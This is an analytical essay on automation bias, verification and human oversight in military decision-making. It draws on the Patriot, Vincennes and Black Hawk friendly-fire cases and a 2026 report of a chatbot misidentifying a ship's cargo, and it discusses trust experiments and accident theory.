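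Approval can also become a formality, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the "rubber stamp" trap. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* explains that one program may merge several analyses that people used to do separately, leaving the user to decide only whether to rely on it. Early reports about Israel's Lavender system suggested that operators had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably incorrect and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If they are right, reviewing each name for longer would not have changed the main decision, which commanders had made when they set the confidence threshold.

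Few studies have measured how much time a person needs to veto a machine's action. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a minimum of five seconds, based partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving with up to about seven seconds. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, a Patriot operator sees a symbol and may have to call another unit to find out whether it is right. Five seconds might be enough to notice a problem, but it is hardly enough to check it.

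### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft automatically answer with a code. It received no reply, and the crew launched a missile.

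The Patriot crew read the symbol correctly, but the symbol was wrong. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent also fitted them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the aircrew could not see. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

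Many accounts of these accidents give the operators only seconds to veto a launch. Cummings and colleagues give about 15 seconds, while *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* gives ten. Both cite the same 2003 document from the Army's air and missile defence command. For the Tornado, the RAF inquiry is a much better source, because it had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. It found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and it describes them launching the missile rather than failing to stop a launch.

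The shorter figures may describe the system's general procedure, in which case 10 seconds would be the low end of a range. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of student slides (Bertuccelli, 2004), cites the same Army command as the source for a range of 10 to 60 seconds for an officer to verify and identify a track, the system's record of an object's path. Detection takes 20 seconds before that, and preparing the launcher takes 20 seconds after it. The total flight time for one type of Iraqi missile is three to four minutes.

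More time would have helped only if the crew had waited before firing. The inquiry concluded that if they had, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi weapons or false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because the crew might have been killed if the symbol had been correct.

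According to Hawley, commanders responded by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby as a precaution, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot. The precaution meant that an order to ready the launchers would let the system fire them automatically, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

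The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, from Central Command, which found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the centre then ordered two missiles launched. The accounts therefore disagree about whether the centre meant to fire, and neither gives the length of any veto window.

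Near Karbala, operators treated a second Patriot battery's missile report as confirmation of the first battery's. The agreement was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If this happened there, the two reports had a common cause, and the second did not independently confirm the first.

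On 25 March, between the two shootdowns, an F-16 pilot received a cockpit warning that a hostile radar was targeting him, and he fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, and nobody was hurt. The pilot had acted on a wrong label from his own equipment, as the Patriot crew had in the first shootdown.

### Why crews relied on the automatic mode

Patriot did well at its main task. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. It counted eight clear successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

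However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. The two shootdowns were a very low rate per sortie, roughly one in 20,500, but friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the objects that Patriot crews engaged (two aircraft and nine missiles). This is the base-rate problem again, with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. The Defense Science Board judged that the largely automatic procedure would have suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war that took place.

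Bertuccelli asks why crews still used the automatic mode if they knew that the radar produced false targets. One answer is that the costs of the two errors seemed very unequal. He suggests that a missed missile could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If p is the probability that a track is a real missile, firing costs fewer lives on average when:

$$p > \frac{\text{deaths from a wrong shot}}{\text{deaths from a wrong shot} + \text{deaths from a missed missile}}$$

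If a wrong shot would kill 10 people and a missed missile would kill 1,000, firing leads to fewer expected deaths than holding fire once the chance that the track is a missile exceeds about 1 per cent. A crew that accepted those numbers would fire even at a track that was almost certainly friendly.

The argument is much weaker for the Tornado. The supposed missile was heading for a radar, not a city. If it would have killed five soldiers, the threshold rises to 2 in 7, or about 29 per cent, because the aircraft carried two people. The formula also assumes that every interceptor hits and that waiting brings no new information, but the RAF inquiry found that waiting probably would have brought some.

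Past success also made people less careful. Patriot had used its automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley heard several anecdotes of near-misses with friendly aircraft. The Army was still very pleased with the system, and afterwards it assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, but the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently criticised the training.

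### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had entered Iranian waters to investigate reports that speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

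Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. They cite earlier CSET research, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Ding gives a narrower account based on the official investigation. Aegis's altitude data correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, a mistake people can make even when they fully trust the machine.

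The display made the mistake easy because it showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. In the middle of a fight, an operator who saw 9,000 feet had to remember whether the previous reading was 7,000 or 11,000, or work it out on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had used earlier naval systems in the Vietnam War. He argued in the 1970s for an indicator of altitude change and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it.

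Ding describes two more ways correct data could have misled the crew. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed how Aegis might have changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 without alerting the operators. When the crew asked about 4474, the computer had already given that number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so the answer would have been accurate but about the wrong aircraft. Alternatively, someone may have read the shrinking distance to the airliner as a shrinking altitude. The evidence doesn't settle which of these happened.

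The official investigation blamed human error, and the inquiries that followed used the term "scenario fulfillment" for people misreading evidence to fit an attack they expect. Later studies that Ding cites put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. These explanations are compatible, because an operator who expected an attack and saw falling numbers had little reason to ask what the numbers measured. Ding also repeats a Newsweek report that one tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and stuck paper notes on his screen.

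A general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made matters worse on the Vincennes, where the altitude data was the best available evidence that the aircraft was not attacking.

Some accidents are harder to assign to one type. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, hours after its strike group first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* blames "a myriad of issues", some of them systemic.

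### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Accidents are too rare and too varied to show how common these errors are, so researchers have turned to experiments. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and first circulating the results in 2023. The sample was representative in seven countries but covered only urban adults in China and Russia.

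Participants classified aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds, half easier and half harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After giving an answer, they received advice in most rounds from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

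Kahn and colleagues report that people in this survey changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly passed extensive testing. Automation bias also followed a curve like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know, so bias does not simply fall as people learn more. The upper end of the curve calls for some caution because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the study's knowledge questions about AI correctly, and four-fifths of the index of AI background was based on familiarity and experience rather than knowledge.

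In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. The comparison group was the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Young public, 2022 | West Point cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
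| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to follow wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 9.0% (143 rounds) | 3.9% (20 rounds) |
| Estimated share who followed when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 15.0–21.3% | 4.4–12.1% |

The estimates in the last two rows come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The model's coefficient implies that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 39 per cent of the public's (confidence interval roughly 19 to 81 per cent). The cadets were probably less likely to follow wrong advice, but the size of the difference is very uncertain because they did so only 20 times.

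The reason for the difference is even less certain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets all came from one academy and took the survey three years after the public, a sample from nine countries surveyed in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but whether people then follow an AI's advice could well depend on what they have heard about AI since 2022.

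The public's practice score also matters, because 52 per cent is about what guessing between two answers would achieve, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. A difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The cadets' treatment of different advisers is better evidence of calibration. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The young public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Both groups treated AI and human advisers much alike, so the experiment may measure general willingness to take advice more than any special trust in machines.

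Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds for the public and 44 per cent for the cadets, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures look too high. The researchers say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds in total, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. Since the advice was right about half the time, it should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those rounds. The count therefore seems to include, as averse, cadets who were right, learned that the AI agreed and kept their answer. The automation-bias counts do not have this problem, because participants had to change their answer to be counted.

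Neither experiment could detect errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something that the AI had missed. The conditions were also comfortable. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, and they earned a small amount of course credit for finishing it, whether or not their answers were right. Participants were not tired, and they faced neither a superior waiting for an answer nor an incoming missile. An Army general described the Patriot operators' problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and a ten-round survey does not reproduce either condition. Fear might make people follow a warning more readily, and rank might stop a junior officer from changing an answer that a colonel has already heard, but these experiments cannot show how large either effect would be.

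### Text as a cue to trust

The AI in these experiments gave a simple answer, friendly or enemy. A Patriot symbol is similar in that it comes from a short list and has a fixed meaning, and crews can learn how it tends to fail. After the Tornado inquiry, for example, an instructor could teach crews that a descending aircraft may appear as an anti-radiation missile. A language model, by contrast, can produce a different paragraph each time, and its errors may have no pattern for crews to learn.

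Text can also combine several claims under one expression of confidence. The ICRC contrasts a plain label, such as "armoured fighting vehicle", with an output that gives 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank, calls it a threat and recommends long-range artillery. That output makes four claims: the vehicle is a tank, it belongs to the enemy, it is dangerous, and artillery is the best response. If each were 85 per cent likely to be right, independently of the others, all four would be right only 52 per cent of the time:

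$$0.85^4 \approx 0.52$$

A reader may well apply the 85 per cent to the whole recommendation.

Fluent writing is also a poor guide to accuracy. A human analyst usually has to understand a convoy before she can write a clear, well-organised paragraph about it, so readers have some reason to take good writing as a sign of good analysis. But a language model can write equally well about a convoy it has misidentified. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI systems often produce plausible but false outputs rather than failing obviously. An operator is less likely to suspect such an output than a radar screen full of impossible tracks.

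Text has an advantage over a symbol because it can include reasons. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had read "no IFF reply, descending, speed consistent with a missile or an aircraft", they might have considered that it was a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. But reasons help only if the reader can check them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer.

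Follow-up questions have similar limits. An officer can ask a language model whether it is sure, which he can't do with a symbol, but the second answer comes from the same model and often the same data. Like the second Patriot battery's report, it may make him more confident without giving him much more evidence. The ICRC warns that people rely too heavily on machine output, especially when it fits their expectations. A model that works from a staff's own documents is likely to tell them what they expect often.

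More time doesn't necessarily solve this. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, but the players in the Army War College game took half an hour to notice the flaw in their plan.

Calibrated trust also requires knowing the error rate, which is harder to measure for text than for radar. Engineers can fly a known aircraft past a radar a hundred times and count the wrong symbols. To do the same for summaries, they would first have to agree on what counts as an error, because a summary that leaves out a child near a vehicle may contain no false sentences.

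## How one wrong report passes through several levels of command

An omission in a summary becomes harder to spot each time someone passes the summary on. The first reader may sit next to the analyst and can ask her what she saw. A reader two levels up has only the text, and he will probably write a shorter version for his superior.

### What a claim loses on its way up

Suppose an analyst writes that a ship may be carrying centrifuge parts. She adds that her only evidence is one line in a machine-translated cargo list and that she has low confidence in it. Her section's daily summary has room for one sentence: "A cargo list suggests that the ship is carrying centrifuge parts." The next headquarters shortens this to a line on a slide, "Ship carrying centrifuge parts". Each writer was honest but shortened the text, and cut the caveats first because the sentence still made sense without them.

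If each writer sees only the previous version of a report and keeps a given caveat 80 per cent of the time, the caveat has about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of surviving four rewrites. Once one writer drops the caveat, later writers can't restore it because they never saw it.

Caveats disappear selectively. People are probably quicker to qualify a claim they doubt than one they expected. At Uruzgan, the drone crew added the word "possible" to a report of children that they didn't want to believe.

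A claim can also gain authority on the way up. Intelligence reports have a standard layout with fixed headings and markings, and officers learn to rely on documents that use it. This used to be fairly reasonable, because when one person had to fill in every heading and another had to release the document, the layout was some evidence that two people had looked at the sources. A language model can put a guess into the same layout in seconds, so the layout is now much weaker evidence of care.

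Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. Software that merges sources can blur this record even when every source is accurate. For example, a shipping register and an intercepted phone call may both be correct while the conclusion a program draws from them is wrong. A reader who sees "signals intelligence" in the list of sources may then trust the conclusion as much as the intercept itself.

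Without provenance, readers also can't tell whether two reports are independent. Suppose that one suspicious cargo in a hundred really is illicit, and that a source reports an illicit cargo 20 times as often when there is one as when there isn't. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies them by 20:

| Reports of an illicit cargo | Odds | Probability that it is illicit |
|---|---|---|
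| One | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Two, independent | 400 to 99 | 80% |
| Three, independent | 8,000 to 99 | 99% |
| Three, two of them copies of the first | 20 to 99 | 17% |

An officer who mistakes three copies of one report for three separate sources will be almost certain of something that is probably false. This error, called false corroboration, is much older than AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. The presidential commission that investigated the intelligence failure in 2005 also described a second defector. The agency had warned in 2002 that his information was fabricated, but it did not recall his earlier report, and analysts kept using it.

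Language models can make it harder to recognise that one report was copied from another. A person who copies a report tends to keep much of the wording, so an attentive reader may notice. If a model retrieves one staff's report from a shared database and summarises it for another staff, the wording will be different. But software could also keep track of sources better than people do. A program can attach a source number to every sentence and carry it from one document to the next, which few officers would do by hand when short of time.

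### The Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026), Lillis and Cohen describe a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran.

All of CNN's sources are unnamed, and the number of sources varies for different parts of the story. The table follows Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War With China* (2026), which quotes CNN's report at length, and Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which closely paraphrases it.

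| Step | Sources for it |
|---|---|
| A special operations analyst asks a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. | No number given |
| The chatbot combines public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identifies the cargo. | No number given |
| The analyst uses AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then goes out to military officials. | No number given |
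| US forces make plans to intercept the ship. | Four |
| Armed personnel prepare to board it. | Two |
| Military aircraft are in the air. | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| Just before the operation, officials look into the report more closely and discover the chatbot's error. | No number given |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". | One, for both remarks |

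The planning is therefore the best-supported part of the account. The analyst's use of the chatbot matters most for understanding the error, but it is unclear how many people described it or whether any of them saw it happen. The phrase "almost started a war" is one person's judgement about what a boarding might have led to.

The analyst's second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Ynet and a Romanian retelling, Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, both describe the finished report as the kind of document that military officials trust. An officer who might have asked what the manifest actually listed after reading a chatbot transcript had less reason to ask after reading a standard report.

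CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't judge how bad the mistake was. A tired person could also mistake industrial pumps for centrifuge equipment, but finding nuclear components in a cargo of furniture would be a much stranger error. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

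It is also unclear how officials found the error. They may have run a routine check before boarding, or one of them may have become suspicious by chance. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that it is also unknown which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

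People have made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none. The case suggests that a false report about a cargo can reach the top of a government without a chatbot. It doesn't help us estimate how much more often such reports will appear now that analysts can produce them faster.

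One of CNN's sources claimed that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million people in the department had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Nobody has published the rate of serious false reports, but if one prompt in a million led to one, there would have been tens of them in that time.

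The news coverage lost caveats much as a chain of command does. Ynet attributed the details about the boarding preparations and the aircraft to all four sources. The Indian Express attributed one source's two remarks to two different people, and added that "more experienced analysts" had caught the mistake, a detail missing from retellings closer to the original. TechRadar's headline referred to "nuclear arms" on the ship, although the false report had described components. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* described the near miss as one with "World War III". All these articles relied on CNN, though a reader who found them all might think that several newsrooms had confirmed the story.

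Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's requests for comment. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" and cites a public report as its source. The letter therefore doesn't separately confirm that report, even though two of the senators hold top posts on the committees that oversee intelligence and the armed forces. IANS notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish the failures.

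Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote that the near miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China" and requested a White House briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. FedScoop refers to a "misidentified ship", but in CNN's account the chatbot misidentified the cargo.

The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a related failure, in which the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. The correct information existed somewhere in the system but did not reach the people who needed it, unlike the false information in the ship case, which reached them easily.

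### Twenty steps and four checks

A small error rate at each step adds up over a long chain. Suppose that a file passes through twenty steps, and that people and machines get each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is:

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

Reducing that 18 per cent to 5 per cent would require each step to be right about 99.74 per cent of the time. That is about one error in 390 attempts, a rate so low that few headquarters could measure it.

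The 18 per cent figure assumes that the errors are independent. If no two errors ever occurred together, the chance of at least one would be only slightly higher, at 20 per cent. If a single cause always made all twenty steps fail together, the chance would fall to 1 per cent, but any failure would make the whole file wrong. The 18 per cent also includes harmless errors, such as a misspelt village name, and doesn't account for later steps correcting earlier errors.

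That is what checks are for. Suppose that four reviewers examine a file and each catches 70 per cent of the errors that reach them. If their checks are independent, they miss 0.3⁴ of the errors, or about 0.8 per cent. But suppose the last three reviewers rely on the first, see that someone has already approved the file, and catch only 10 per cent each:

$$0.3 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.22$$

Now 22 per cent of the errors get past all four reviewers, 27 times as many as before. The first reviewer alone would have missed 30 per cent, so the other three together catch only another 8 per cent of the errors.

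The two calculations can be combined for 1,000 files if each faulty file contains one error. About 182 files would be faulty. One check would leave 55 of them, four independent checks would leave one or two, and one real check followed by three dependent ones would leave 40.

The 10 per cent figure is an assumption, and some reviewers may do worse. In the launcher example, a legal adviser, a policy adviser and a commander all read the same file before approving the strike. The lawyer may be excellent at noticing an unlawful strike but have no way to find out that the launcher is a bus, so she takes the identification as given. A file with four signatures can therefore contain four different checks, each made by only one person.

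Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much. Three more reviewers who each catch 10 per cent would reduce the share of missed errors from 22 to 16 per cent. A single reviewer who goes back to the original evidence and catches 70 per cent would reduce it to about 7 per cent. In the ship case, the officials who finally looked beyond the report seem to have made this second kind of check.

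### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. No AI was involved. The fighters and the helicopters belonged to the same operation, which protected Iraqi Kurds and enforced a no-fly zone. An Air Force AWACS radar plane with a crew of 19 was in the air to control both. Four separate safeguards should have prevented the accident. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, reconstructed it in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

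The operation's rules barred aircraft from entering the zone until fighters had searched it with radar, so the F-15 pilots expected to find no friendly aircraft there. But Army helicopters regularly entered before then, and the flight sheet in the F-15 cockpits did not list them.

The second was the AWACS, where one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled aircraft inside it. The Black Hawks stayed on the first controller's frequency after they entered the zone, as they usually did, so the F-15 pilots could not hear them. The helicopters then flew among mountains and faded from the radar screens, and their controller removed their label. When the lead F-15 pilot reported a contact soon afterwards, the other controller replied that he saw nothing there.

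The third was IFF, the coded radio query that had also failed to identify the Tornado in 2003. The F-15s sent two types of query. The Black Hawks answered the first with a code that was valid in Turkey but not in the zone, because nobody had told the Army crews to change it at the border. The second type should have worked anyway, but the lead pilot got only a brief friendly reply, and investigators never fully explained why.

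The fourth was the pilots' eyesight. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters and took them for Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq used. They were Black Hawks carrying extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more like Hinds. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered, "Tally two," which means "I see two." The wingman later explained that he had meant two helicopters of some kind, but the lead pilot took the reply as confirmation that they were Hinds. Each pilot then fired a missile, about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

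The wingman's reply, "Tally two," only appeared to corroborate the lead pilot's report. The wingman saw the helicopters himself and could have provided independent evidence, but the lead pilot had included the answer he expected in his question.

The other safeguards were less independent than they appeared. The schedule, the radio frequency and the first IFF code all failed because the Air Force had never properly included the Army helicopters in its planning. Snook calls the underlying process "practical drift", in which each unit gradually adapts the written rules to its own work while assuming that everyone else still follows them. The Army crews had good reasons to use one frequency, and the arrangement had caused no such accident in three years. The danger appeared only when both groups had to rely on the same rules at the same time.

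The Black Hawks might well have survived if the fighter pilots and both controllers had shared a single map showing where every friendly aircraft was. Providing such a map is the main purpose of systems like Maven. Someone would still have had to enter the helicopters on the map and keep their label on the screen after the radar lost them.

### Are such accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly follows another in a fixed order, with little slack.

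A system with both properties is dangerous because small failures will sometimes combine in unexpected ways, and nobody will have time to work out what is happening. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices help only partly, since each is another part that can interact with the rest.

Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict procedures set from above. An organisation that runs a system with both properties can't fully satisfy both needs. Mission command has the same problem when a subordinate is free to act but relies on a screen whose contents other headquarters produced.

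Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) applies normal accident theory to weapons that select and attack targets themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), by Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, extends the theory to AI in general, arguing that AI systems are already highly complex and will become tightly coupled as more algorithms interact directly, so a normal accident will eventually happen.

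Decision support fits the theory less well than weapons that fire by themselves, because a person reads the output and can usually wait before acting, which makes the coupling loose. The coupling tightens when one program's output goes directly into another, or when a commander has promised an answer within minutes. If the steps were automated, a false cargo identification could change a ship's colour on a map, move it up a target list and send a patrol aircraft towards it before anyone had read the original finding.

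An accident involving the Chinese ship would probably not have met Perrow's definition of a normal accident. Based on the public evidence, one component failed and its error followed a fairly simple path. Ships are also slow, so a headquarters would normally have hours or days to examine the manifest of a vessel crossing the Middle East's shipping lanes. Any lack of time in this case came mostly from how people responded to the report. The Black Hawk shootdown fits the definition better because several minor arrangements combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and the final minutes left little time for correction.

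The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. From the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where they found fewer serious accidents than his theory seemed to imply. They called these high-reliability organisations. Crews had overlapping duties, watched one another's work and discussed small errors before they grew. When time was short, whoever knew most about the problem made the decision, regardless of rank.

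In one story from this research, a sailor on the carrier USS Carl Vinson realised that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine could suck it in. He reported it, and the crew sent the airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while they searched. His commander praised him at a ceremony the next day. An intelligence staff with the same habits would thank an analyst who admitted that her chatbot had misread a manifest, even if aircraft had already taken off.

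The Pentagon meets some of these conditions poorly. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays CNN's finding that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and have no common standards for verifying the tools' output. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field that had declined over two decades. A decline like that makes it harder to pass a decision to the person who knows most.

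The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. He had expected the high-reliability view to fit the evidence better, because these forces had avoided accidental nuclear war. But he moved towards Perrow's view after finding archival records of many dangerous incidents, and of organisations that often protected their reputations instead of learning from the incidents. Sagan also warned that backups can make people less careful, since each person assumes that someone else will catch a mistake, as with the three dependent reviewers in the calculation.

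Neither side has won the argument. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, objected in 1999 that Perrow's two properties are hard to measure and that few real accidents match his definition. Nancy Leveson and colleagues criticised both schools in 2009, pointing out that engineers had designed air traffic control to keep coupling loose, for example by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. Its good safety record is therefore weak evidence against Perrow, who never claimed that loosely coupled systems must fail. But it does suggest that a staff can reduce the danger by building in delays and separate sources of information.

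Perrow's supporters could cite the case of the Chinese ship because a false report got as far as an armed boarding party, and his critics could cite it because officials stopped the operation in time. The case would support the critics more if those officials were following a routine that works every time than if one of them happened to be curious. The inspectors general could find out which it was if Hegseth and Clayton give them the access the senators requested.

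## Pressure from higher command to intervene quickly

An officer who wants time to check a report may have a superior watching the same screen. Live video and shared maps let a general, or a president, follow an action thousands of miles away and give orders while it is under way. Their involvement sometimes stops a mistake, but it can also push staff to act on a report they would otherwise have checked, or move the decision to someone who understands the scene less well.

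### Mission command and the person on the spot

Armies that practise mission command try to keep such interventions rare. Mission command goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes its origin partly to technology, which had led armies to move so fast and fight over such distances that one general could no longer direct a whole battle. He instead stated what he wanted and left the method to officers who could see the ground.

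Suppose a brigade commander tells a captain to keep the enemy from crossing a river before dawn. If the captain finds that the bridge he meant to defend has collapsed, he can move his company to a ford without asking anyone. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Australian doctrine, this freedom requires the two officers to trust each other and understand the problem in the same way. The commander must also explain the operation's purpose, method and desired result, known as the commander's intent, and accept some risk.

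Mission command is based on the assumption that the captain knows more about the river than his superior does, but his superior may know more about other things. For example, the brigade commander may have heard that a ceasefire begins at dawn, and unless he passes that on, the captain may start a fight that no longer matters.

Armies also disagree about how much they delegate. NATO's definition combines centralised intent with decentralised execution. The article on AI and military decision-making objects that decentralised execution alone means little, since even Russian units carry out their detailed orders locally. In its interpretation, subordinates must be free to decide as well as to execute.

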